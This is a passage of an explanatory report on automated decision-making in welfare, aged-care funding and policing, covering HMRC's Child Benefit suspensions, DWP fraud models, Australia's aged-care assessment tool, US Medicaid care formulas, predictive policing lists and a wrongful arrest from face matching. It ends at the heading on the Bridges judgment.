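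Many families had returned by a route that the data did not cover. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* mentions short holidays, which are well within the usual limit of about eight weeks abroad. A parent might fly from Belfast to Spain, fly back to Dublin and drive home across the border. The Home Office would have a record of her departure but not of her return. Others had never left, including a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

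HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because its staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. But the staff suspended payments before families had supplied any evidence, so they could not protect anyone whose flight record was incomplete.

### How many of the families were eligible

By the end of October 2025, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported in January that 17,048 of them (72 per cent) had got their payments back by the end of December. HMRC later found that it had miscounted by including people it had screened out without opening an enquiry, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter from March.

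The most recent count comes from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), who wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 2 September.

| Position at | Eligible, or payment resumed | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | about 5,600 |
| End of December 2025, as corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| End of February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
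| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

About 61 per cent of the families were therefore eligible and 39 per cent were not, whereas HMRC's internal report had predicted that around 64 per cent would be ineligible. The January figures understated the share who were ineligible, partly because of the counting error and partly because eligible families had good reason to reply quickly. By the end of December, only 8 per cent of the closed cases had ended with the family being found ineligible. Most of the other cases ended that way in January and February.

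The final figure isn't exact either. HMRC ended the payments of people who did not reply, so some of the 9,300 may have been eligible parents who never saw the letter or gave up on answering it. After the complaints began, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which made it easier for an ineligible person to keep the benefit. Ineligible people were not necessarily committing fraud, since many people who move abroad forget to tell HMRC.

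The missing payroll check explains only part of the problem. When HMRC applied a simplified version to the open cases in the autumn, it cleared 5,327 people. Another 8,829 were eligible but did not pass that check, perhaps because they were self-employed or not working. Even if HMRC had used the simplified version from the start, which was more generous than the original, it would still have stopped payments to thousands of eligible families, so the decision to suspend payments first did more damage than the decision to drop the check.

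The match was much less accurate in Northern Ireland than overall. Marks reports that HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there and found 744 of them eligible, so the match was right in only about 10 per cent of these cases. The overall figure of 39 per cent hid this problem, which HMRC could have anticipated because the gap in the data at the Irish border was already documented.

HMRC learned of the problem in mid-October 2025, as calls from claimants rose and members of Parliament passed on complaints. In the week of 20 October it opened 5,240 new enquiries, more than in any previous week. It stopped opening them at the end of the month, apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and backdated the payments it restored. It also offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of about £63. HMRC points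 to this as a sign that there were few serious complaints, but parents had to ask for the money and prove their loss, so the total is a poor measure of how many families suffered one.

Since March 2026, HMRC has written to families and given them a month to reply before suspending payments. If they don't reply, it suspends the payment and allows another month before making a final decision. The payroll check is back at the start of the process, and the travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel. Claimants in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland are exempt.

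Marks says that HMRC found the claimant ineligible in almost half of the roughly 650 enquiries it had completed under the new process by late July, and he presents this as an improvement on 39 per cent. It may be, but HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by then, and in the first round the cases that closed early were a poor guide to the rest.

Defenders of the scheme can point to its savings, which HMRC estimates at £60 million for the first round. That is less than half of the £128 million HMRC had expected for the first year, and Marks now expects the five-year savings to fall short of the £350 million that the government announced in 2024. The National Audit Office wants HMRC to keep experimenting with this kind of data, but objects to how HMRC managed the scheme and to the number of eligible families it cut off. The distinction is fair, since the pilot found many claims that HMRC would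 otherwise have missed. In 2026 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee opened its own inquiry, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), into how government can try out such methods without repeating the mistakes.

### Universal Credit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks some people for fraud before it has paid them anything. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, wait weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they later repay. Since 2021 the DWP has used a machine-learning model to score these requests for the risk of fraud. An official reviews the available information on the requests with the highest scores and approves or refuses each advance.

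A wrong flag here delays payment to someone who needs money to get through the wait. That is less drastic than ending a benefit a family already relies on, and an official sees the file before any refusal.

*What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests for advances, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in the first year and a half of online applications. By 2024-25 the estimated annual loss had fallen to between zero and £60 million, but the department attributes most of that fall to controls other than the model. The model saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that officials then refused. By comparison, the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25 alone.

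A spokesperson told Trendall that the model is "three times better at identifying fraud risk". Its precision could still be low if this kind of fraud is rare. If 2 per cent of requests were fraudulent, 94 per cent of those selected by a model three times better than chance would still come from honest applicants. Calculating the model's actual precision would require comparing the 7,000 refusals with the total number of requests it referred to officials.

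The department's own fairness analysis, published in July 2025, found problems with age and nationality. Trendall quotes its conclusion that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect". Applicants aged 35 and over were more likely than younger ones to be referred, but officials were less likely to refuse their requests after reviewing them. The model was evidently flagging people in this age group with less reason.

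The result for nationality is harder to interpret. The model referred applicants from abroad more often than British ones, but officials refused the same proportion of referred requests in both groups. Honest foreign applicants can still face more checks than honest British ones, even though the department might take the equal refusal rates as a sign that the referrals were equally justified. Suppose there are 10,000 applicants in each group, and the model refers 200 British applicants and 400 foreign ones. If officials refuse 50 of the British applicants and 100 of the foreign ones, they have refused 25 per cent of referrals in both groups, but 300 honest foreign applicants have faced a check, compared with 150 honest British ones.

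If fraud really is twice as common in the second group, a difference like this is hard to avoid without making the model less effective. The department cannot tell whether it is from the referred cases alone, because it also needs to know how much fraud occurred among people the model did not flag. It could estimate this by checking a random sample of requests in the same way. The same official could review both the flagged and the randomly chosen cases without knowing which were flagged, which would also test the assumption that an official's refusal is proof of fraud.

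The department could fully measure the risk of discrimination only for age, because it lacked enough data on the other legally protected characteristics. In evidence to Parliament quoted by Trendall, Amnesty International argued that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" while treating the lack of data as an excuse. The department has promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis.

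### Choosing which claims to review

The same department is testing another model to help choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which officials check whether the payments are correct. The permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, says the model would help officials decide which cases to look at first, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A department spokesperson added that a member of staff will always make the decision on the claim, and that the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments.

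Critics at the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, say that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, so the other 79 per cent put people through an intrusive and often stressful check for nothing. They also note that earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreign nationals, and they fear that a model trained on past cases will do the same.

Both figures can be correct, because a minority of reviews can uncover a great deal of money. They describe the review programme as a whole, not the new model. The low proportion of errors is the best argument for trying a model, since better selection would spare more people a pointless review. Whether the new model selects better depends on how its results compare with those of the present method and of random selection. Healey has said the department would consider alternatives if the model did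 not perform as expected.

The assurance that staff make the decision applies only to the outcome of a review, not to who is selected for one. The department also says that some of the selection criteria must stay confidential so that fraudsters can't exploit them. That concern is reasonable, but the confidentiality means a claimant can't dispute the reason she was selected, even if it was a wrong date or someone else's record.

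In October 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions issued its first notice requiring banks to flag accounts that suggest a claimant may have too much in savings or have stayed abroad too long. The department's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* begins with a warning to "benefits cheats" but later explains, more accurately, that a flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing. A bank balance above the limit might include money that the law disregards, and a family with no recorded return flight might have driven home from Dublin.

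## What happens when a formula decides how much care a person gets?

A programme that pays for care at home has to judge how much help a person needs to wash, eat and stay safe. This is less definite than the facts a fraud check looks for, such as whether a family still lives in Britain. Nurses and social workers used to make the judgment. Many agencies now ask them to fill in a standard questionnaire, and software converts the answers into a budget.

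### From an answer to a budget

In a simple version, each answer is worth a number of points. The software adds them up, and the total determines the person's funding level. Other tools sort people through a series of branching questions, but they also have cut-offs.

Suppose Ruth, who is 81, has arthritis. Most mornings she dresses herself, though it takes half an hour, and on bad days her daughter does the buttons. One assessor visits on a good day and another on a bad day.

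| Question | Monday's answer | Points | Thursday's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Uses a frame | 3 | Uses a frame | 3 |
| Bathing | Needs help | 4 | Needs help | 4 |
| Dressing | Manages alone | 0 | Needs some help | 2 |
| Memory | Sometimes forgets | 3 | Sometimes forgets | 3 |
| Cooking | Needs help | 3 | Needs help | 3 |
| Total | | 13 | | 15 |

Suppose a score of up to 7 points brings A$12,000 of care a year, 8 to 13 points brings A$20,000, and 14 or more brings A$32,000. The answer about dressing then makes a difference of A$12,000 a year to Ruth's care. If her other answers had added up to 9 points, it would have made no difference. Neither assessor made a mistake, because the form had no option for someone whose ability varies from day to day.

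A government can also use the cut-offs to control spending. If it raised the top cut-off from 14 points to 16, Ruth would get A$20,000 whichever assessor came, even though her arthritis had not changed. *Public Benefits*, a page by the American research group Upturn, describes the formulas for home care in the United States as political and budgetary tools that are not designed to meet people's needs. That may not be true of every formula, but a government can reduce care by changing a cut-off that few people know about.

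### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

In November 2025 Australia introduced Support at Home, a programme that helps older people stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews each applicant and records the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) allows assessors to enter answers online, use an app that works offline, or write answers on a paper form and copy them into the system later.

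In Australia's aged care system, one algorithm assigns each person to one of eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. According to *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* in the Hindustan Times, a result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

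How long people wait for care can matter as much as how much they get. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, HeadTopics' summary of a report by the broadcaster ABC. Figures from earlier in the year showed that over 6,400 people had died while waiting for funding, but they do not show how many of those deaths would have been prevented by earlier help.

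Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care* reports that the health department insists the tool is a rules-based classification algorithm, not artificial intelligence. The national audit office (ANAO) describes it the same way in *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. The workings of such a tool can be explained, so if the public could not understand it, the department had not explained it well enough.

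It is harder to tell whether the levels match what people need. The Hindustan Times article describes the best method, which is to assess many older people, record the care they receive, and check whether that care leads to good results. The article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person who gave certain answers would need.

The article also warns that the questionnaire combines 11 existing tests, each with its own error rate, and that the errors compound. But errors can also cancel out, since a score that is too high on one test can offset a score that is too low on another. If several of the tests miss the same problem, such as dementia in someone who talks well for an hour, their errors will be in the same direction and add up. Only a comparison with the care people turn out to need would show whether the errors compound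 overall.

### How assessors lost the power to disagree

The department promised in early guidance that assessors could override the result, but removed this function before the launch, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Officials told a Senate hearing that they had not consulted care providers or consumer advocates about the removal. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, told a journalist that she felt "fury" at what it had become.

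The legal basis for the ban was unclear. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, pointed out that the user guide forbids assessors to override a classification but cites a rule that does not mention overriding. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later concluded that the law gives assessors no authority to replace the result. These points are compatible because an official needs a legal power to make a decision. If the legislation leaves the classification to the software and gives assessors no power over it, they cannot lawfully change it, even if no rule forbids them to.

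Assessors still prepare the support plan and approve some services within the level the software has set. They can also correct the answers they entered. An assessor who is sure that the level is too low might change her answers to show greater need until it rises. Her client would get the right care, but the records would make the formula look more accurate than it was, and a client with the same needs would get less care if a more scrupulous assessor left the answers alone.

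The formula's limits were clearest for people with motor neurone disease. The disease can take away a person's ability to walk, swallow or breathe within months, so a score based on what they can do today will soon be out of date. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* reports that one family told the Ombudsman their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. In April 2026 the patients' association MND Australia asked for an inquiry into the algorithm itself, not only into complaints about it (*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*, 2026). On 3 June the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease, but people with other illnesses that progress just as quickly still depend on the general formula.

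Liao reports 989 requests for internal review since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year under the old system. By early June the department had closed 606 of them. It had confirmed 92 decisions and changed 132, while applicants had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. The department therefore changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions that it either confirmed or changed. This is not the tool's error rate, because people seldom ask for a review when they are satisfied, and some changes may have corrected a wrongly recorded answer rather than a bad formula.

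### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He wrote that the tool was a "technological black box" without more transparency. Orange City Life, a local newspaper, reports that he thought the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal framework and perhaps still did.

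The Ombudsman also found that the department had failed to carry out two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. The first was to give people a way to seek review, explain automated decisions in plain language, and publish the business rules and algorithms. The second was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions. The department had released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment. Reproducing an assessment is a good test of the disclosure, because people may learn from a general description which topics matter and still be unable to check whether Ruth's 13 points were right.

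The department defended its preparation of the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25, which it had used to adjust the funding algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Testing the questions is useful, but it cannot show what happens when a later algorithm uses the answers to make a final decision that no assessor can change.

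Some of the faults lay outside the software. The department had not enforced the quality checks in its contracts with assessment companies or verified that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian report. If an unqualified assessor mistakes confusion for poor hearing, even an excellent formula will produce the wrong level. SocialMag adds that the department had made too little use of complaints to detect problems.

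Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law so that the officials who approve assessments could replace a result with their own decision if it was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also called for a comprehensive review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, an independent clinical evaluation, clearer explanations of how to seek review, and stronger audits. The department only "noted" the recommendation on overriding results and pointed to its own, narrower procedure for complex cases.

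The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or count how many people received a wrong one. Orange City Life reports that many outcomes were inappropriate, but the evidence for that consists of complaints and individual cases. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* mentions more than 150 examples of wrong results collected by Ageing Australia, an association of care providers. Those examples justify a proper study but cannot replace one, since the association chose them and its members earn more when clients receive more funding.

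### The case for a fixed rule

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has answered its critics by saying that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. Its page *About aged care assessments* lists inconsistent assessments among the problems with the previous arrangements, under which older people often had to move between assessment organisations as their needs changed. Under a system based on personal judgment, a confident applicant with a persistent daughter might well get more care than a shy one who lives alone.

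A formula removes that advantage only after the answers have been entered. Ruth received two different budgets from the same formula because two assessors described her differently. To measure how consistent the whole process is, the department could send two assessors to the same people, without telling either what the other recorded, and compare the resulting levels.

Overrides could also create new unfairness. Aged Care Insite describes the Senate's bill as allowing assessors to overturn a result that underestimates a person's needs or priority. If assessors only corrected results upwards, the programme would cost more. Raising 10,000 people by one level, at an average of A$10,000 each, would add A$100 million a year, and under a fixed budget other people would have to wait longer. This risk is a reason to record and explain each override and to compare assessors with one another, but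 it does not justify leaving someone at a level that everyone who has met them thinks is wrong.

A lack of money was also not the only constraint. According to HeadTopics, Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament, told the House that the government had spent A$1.4 billion less than planned in the last financial year. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae blamed providers' limited capacity. If he is right, some people would not have received more care even at a higher funding level, because nobody was available to provide it.

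### What Parliament and the government did next

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, although the governing Labor party voted against it. The bill would also require notices to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a new assessment if they believed the result was wrong. The Greens, one of the parties behind the bill, called the vote a humiliation for the government in their statement *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). To become law, the bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

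Rae responded by promising a different form of human oversight, to be worked out over the Australian winter (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Under the resulting procedure, assessors can refer complex cases to the department. Anderson doubted this was enough. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people challenge decisions, called the procedure sensible but wanted to know how someone could appeal. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of that year.

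These plans and the bill differ in who can change the level of care. An override lets the assessor who has just met the person change it herself, while a referral requires her to persuade an official who has not met the person that the case is exceptional. The person may wait at the wrong level in the meantime. If the formula underestimates a common condition, many of the people affected will not be exceptional cases.

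A Senate committee examining the whole programme also sided with the critics. In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care had argued to the committee for a "preventive reset" in *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026). The committee's interim report in November 2026 made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow overrides. Labor's senators reserved their position until the final report, which the committee has postponed to November 2027.

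### Arkansas: a formula replaces the nurses

American courts had dealt with similar formulas several years earlier. Medicaid, a joint federal and state programme that provides public health insurance for people on low incomes, can pay for carers at home for people who would otherwise need to live in an institution. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, reviews a decade of litigation, and lawsuits over such care are an important part of it.

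Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of care each person should get. The state then brought in an algorithm that placed people in one of 23 groups based on their answers to a long questionnaire. Each group had a fixed number of hours. The nurses still asked the questions but could no longer adjust the hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours a week. The algorithm gave her 32, although her condition had not improved.

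Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients sued the state's Department of Human Services. According to press accounts of the litigation, a contractor had installed a version of the algorithm that failed to account for diabetes, and another coding error kept cerebral palsy from counting as it should. The second error affected hundreds of people, most of whom received too few hours. A nurse who had filled in the questionnaire correctly would not have seen either error.

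In the same accounts, an assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because he had no foot. The answer was true, but it lowered the algorithm's estimate of how much help he needed. The fault was in the question, whose author had not thought of amputees, so repairing the code would not have fixed it.

In 2017 a state judge temporarily barred the department from using the algorithm to set the plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order that November. In May 2018 the judge made the ban permanent because the department had not properly told the public about the new method and invited comments before adopting it. The judge also blocked the department's attempt to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule.

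Because the ruling concerned procedure, it did not require any future formula to be accurate. Arkansas could adopt another one after giving proper notice, and it switched to a different assessment system in 2019. A duty to consult still has some practical value. If the department had published the method in advance, a doctor or patient might have asked why it left out diabetes.

### Idaho: a formula built on discarded records

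In Idaho, the dispute was about the data. The state used a formula based on past spending to set a yearly care budget for each adult with a developmental disability in its Medicaid programme. In 2011 many budgets fell, and the letters giving the new amounts did not explain them. When lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for the formula, the state called it a trade secret. The lawyers filed *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which became a class action for about 4,000 people, and obtained the formula through the court.

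According to the ACLU's account of the case, the state threw out about two-thirds of the records it had collected to build the formula because they contained errors or gaps. The ACLU also says that the state's own tests found differences between regions that nobody could explain, and that the plaintiffs' experts found basic statistical flaws in the formula.

Throwing out bad records can bias the result. Suppose a state has 900 records. The 300 complete ones come mostly from people with simple needs, whose care costs $30,000 a year on average. The 600 incomplete ones come from people with several carers and a lot of paperwork, whose care costs $45,000 on average. The true average is (300 × 30,000 + 600 × 45,000) / 900 = $40,000, but the complete records alone give $30,000. It is uncertain whether Idaho's missing records lowered its budgets in this way. To find out, the state would have had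 to compare the people it left out with those it kept.

The courts first dealt with the letters. A preliminary order stopped the state from cutting budgets without an adequate explanation, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2015. In March 2016 the trial judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily. This violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the state takes something away. He ordered the state to correct the system and improve its notices and appeals. In a settlement approved in 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new method and to involve people with disabilities in the work.

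The Idaho ruling is therefore a stronger precedent against bad formulas than the one in Arkansas, because the judge examined whether the method worked. It also shows how much a challenge depends on getting access to the formula. The National Health Law Program's page *Fairness in Automated Decision-Making Systems* argues that people should be able to find out that an agency used an automated system and what error it made, and then have the error fixed. In Idaho, people had to bring a federal lawsuit to find out about the system and its errors.

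In *Olmstead* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that keeping disabled people in institutions without justification can be unlawful discrimination. *How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled Peoples Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021), an article published by the disability rights organisation DREDF, discusses *Waskul*, one of the first cases in which an appeals court applied that principle to a benefits formula. By this reasoning, a state could follow every procedure, use clean data and still break the law if its formula gave people so little help that they risked having to move into an institution.

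### Turning a statute into code

Two of the better-known disputes over care formulas arose in Arkansas and Idaho. In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas analysed 71 federal and state court dockets, the official files of lawsuits, in which people had contested algorithmic decisions about disability, unemployment and food benefits. The study found that results departed from the law when flawed data, bad design choices or a system's inherent limits interfered with the translation of the statute into computer rules.

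Idaho's discarded records are an example of flawed data, and Michigan's unemployment software, which treated a failure to respond as proof of fraud, is one of bad design. Formulas reach their inherent limits when the law requires something that no fixed set of answers can capture.

Suppose a statute promises "enough help to live safely at home". Software cannot measure safety directly, so the designers might count a person's falls in the past 90 days. People who fall frequently do need more help, but so does a woman who is too frightened to leave her bed. She has no falls, so the formula gives her fewer hours than a neighbour who trips while walking to the shops. Replaying the decision would not reveal the error, because the assessor recorded the falls honestly and the program counted them correctly. The designers made the error earlier, when they replaced a legal standard with a number.

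A lawyer who compares the specification with the statute might notice the problem, and so might a nurse who knows such patients, but each would need to see the other's half of the work. A similar gap between lawyers and policy staff led to the Australian employment department's unlawful cancellations. Gules-Guctas argues for coordinated oversight of a system's legal, organisational and technical sides, instead of repairs after it fails.

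Court files are useful for this kind of research because lawsuits can force an agency to hand over code, data and internal emails, but they are a poor guide to how often formulas go wrong. An error appears in them only if someone notices it, finds a lawyer and pursues the case for years, and a person who receives too many hours of care has no reason to sue.

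## What went wrong when police relied on risk lists and face matching?

The people who fought the care formulas in Arkansas and Idaho knew that the state had cut their help, but police seldom tell people that software has scored them or picked out their photograph. An innocent person may find out only when officers come to arrest him, and many people never find out.

A risk list scores people or places by risk, based on past police records. A face-matching system compares an image, perhaps from a shop's camera, with stored photographs and returns the ones that look most like it.

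### How a risk list feeds on its own records

The Los Angeles Police Department ranked "chronic offenders" with a points system, which the Police Commission's inspector general describes in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). At first, a person got five points each for belonging to a gang, being on parole or probation, having been arrested with a handgun, and having a violent crime on his record. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point. Each police area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points so that officers could seek them out.

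Suppose two cousins, Andre and Marcus, have 15 points each and behave identically. Only one place is left on the list, and Andre gets it. Officers look out for him and record six contacts over the next year, while nobody looks for Marcus. Being on the list has raised Andre's score to 21 while Marcus still has 15, so Andre stays on it. Department staff said that a contact counted only if it involved a gun, which would weaken this effect, but none of their documents defined "contact". From 2017 each arrest for a violent crime added five points, and the instructions did not say what to do if prosecutors rejected the case.

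Lists of places can have the same fault if they include offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession, because officers find more of these offences where they spend more time. The risk is smaller for car theft, which owners usually report wherever it happens.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began scoring people on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. Everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, even for a minor, non-violent offence. By July 2018 the list covered 399,412 people. It left out gunshot victims who had never been arrested, although it was meant to predict victims as well as offenders.

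The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the model treated an arrest as proof of a crime. If police arrested the wrong man for carrying a gun and prosecutors dropped the case, the arrest could still raise his score. A high score could lead to an official warning visit, and anyone arrested after such a visit could face harsher charges.

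The scores were also out of date. The department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who stayed out of trouble during that time kept his old score. Some officers misunderstood what a score meant. One commander estimated that about 95 per cent of the people on the list were gang members or associates, but 16 per cent were confirmed members in the department's data.

The inspectors could find out who had a score and which facts went into it, but not what officers had done with it. Any officer could look up the scores, and nobody monitored who did. Senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff's office had it under a 2015 agreement. Police also sent some scores to prosecutors.

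The Chicago Office of Inspector General called the scores unreliable because the data behind them were poor, but it did not test how well the scores predicted shootings. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had evaluated only the first version of the model. By the time it published the results, the police department was using the fifth.

The programme ended on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ran out. The department had no plan to pay for it without the grant. As late as August, the department did not have a copy of the model, which university researchers ran on its behalf, so it could not have rerun the model to check a person's score.

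### LASER and PredPol in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles points system was part of Operation LASER, which began in 2011 and also directed patrols to areas with a lot of gun crime. The inspector general visited eight police areas and found that two ignored the points, while five took informal suggestions from officers. The database listed 637 people, 112 of whom had no points. Of the 255 people with detailed scores, 44 per cent had at most one recorded arrest for a violent crime.

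About 84 per cent of the people on the active list were Latino or Black, close to their 83 per cent share of arrests for violent crime. This similarity does not show whether the arrests themselves were fair.

The records also did not make clear how LASER had affected the people on its list. Arrests made up about a third of the database entries, but in most cases the inspectors could not tell whether the programme had led to the arrest or a clerk had merely noted it. A checkbox showed whether someone was on the active list, but there were no dates, so nobody could work out how long anyone had been on it.

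The patrol figures had similar problems. Up to a third of the time police supposedly spent in LASER zones came from cars parked at police stations inside the zones.

PredPol, a commercial program, predicted where thieves would next steal cars or break into them. Two systems recorded how long officers spent at the predicted places, and their totals differed widely. In the Harbor area, one recorded 9 hours for 2018 and the other recorded 373. In January 2019, about three-quarters of the visits lasted less than a minute, so most of them were probably officers driving past.

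The police's evidence that the programmes worked was weak. In Newton, where LASER started, murders fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, and violent crime fell by 19 per cent. However, the firm that reported these results had helped design the programme, and one area's murder count can change a lot from year to year. Across the city, violent crime fell by 5 per cent in LASER zones between 2017 and 2018 and by 4 per cent in the rest of the same police areas, a difference too small to credit to the programme.

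The evidence for PredPol was better, because it came from a randomised trial. Crime was almost twice as likely in the places the software chose as in those human analysts chose. Patrols based on the software reduced crime by 7.4 per cent, twice the reduction from patrols based on the analysts' choices. A second study of the trial found no statistically significant change in the proportion of arrested people who belonged to ethnic minorities.

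At the March 2019 hearing on the audit, police chief Michel Moore defended data-driven policing as an improvement, according to CBS News. But he ended LASER the next month, a day after members of the civilian oversight panel questioned whether such strategies worked, the Los Angeles Times reported in *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). Critics had also complained that the programmes unfairly targeted Black and Latino communities.

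Moore dropped PredPol in April 2020 because of the pandemic's effect on the city's budget, and BuzzFeed News reported that he denied in a memo that the decision was connected to activists' concerns. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes him on projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The city therefore never decided whether PredPol was fair or effective.

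### Why a larger gallery returns more wrong faces

Face-matching software turns each face into a set of numbers and gives each pair of faces a similarity score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system reports a possible match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more true ones.

If two photographs of different people have a one-in-a-million chance of matching at a certain threshold, the expected number of wrong candidates in a search is the number of photographs in the gallery divided by a million.

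| Photographs in the gallery | Expected wrong candidates per search |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 19,000,000 | 19 |

The smallest gallery would produce a wrong candidate about once in 500 searches, and the largest would produce 19 in a typical search. To make wrong candidates as rare in the largest gallery as in the smallest, the police would need a threshold at which only about one pair in 10 billion matched by mistake, and the search would then miss more of the true matches.

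The wrong candidates that face matching returns are the people in the gallery who look most like the suspect. A witness who sees one of them in an identity parade may well pick that person, so the witness's choice is much weaker evidence than it seems.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for 30 hours, according to an account by his lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*. Newsday (2024) reports that software had matched his driving licence photograph with security video of a man in a watch shop, and that police wrongly accused him of shoplifting. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face match.

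Williams sued. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of his arrest warrant application, and that the city had no policy on face matching at the time. Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000, without admitting liability. By then two other people had reported being wrongfully arrested in the city, and all three were Black, according to the ACLU of Michigan. One of the two was eight months pregnant when police accused her of carjacking.

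The settlement, which appears in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), limits when police can use the software. They may search only with still images, and only when investigating murder, sexual assault, robbery, aggravated assault or the most serious kind of home invasion. Under these rules, they could not have searched for a shoplifter. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match.

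Police now need independent evidence, in addition to the face match and any identity parade, to make an arrest. They also need an independent reason to put someone in a parade, and may show the photographs only to an actual eyewitness.

The agreement requires much better records than the magistrate had in Williams's case. Police must attach a report on the match to any request for a warrant. The report must include the original image and list any edits or flaws, such as poor light. It must also warn that the result will always be false if the suspect's photograph is not in the gallery.

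Another required detail is the number of other photographs of the candidate in the gallery. If the gallery held six photographs of Williams and only one resembled the thief, a defence lawyer would want to know about the other five.

Detroit also had to audit its past cases within 180 days. The auditors were to start from the police unit's log of search requests, which went back to February 2017, and find every match that had led to an arrest or a warrant up to August 2023. They would then check each case for independent evidence and tell the prosecutor if there was none. The audit was possible only because the log existed, and it would miss any search officers had not entered.

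The auditors worked for the police department, and the settlement did not require them to contact the people arrested. An ACLU summary (2024) says only that prosecutors "may" pass the information to defence lawyers. A federal court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

### The Bridges judgment

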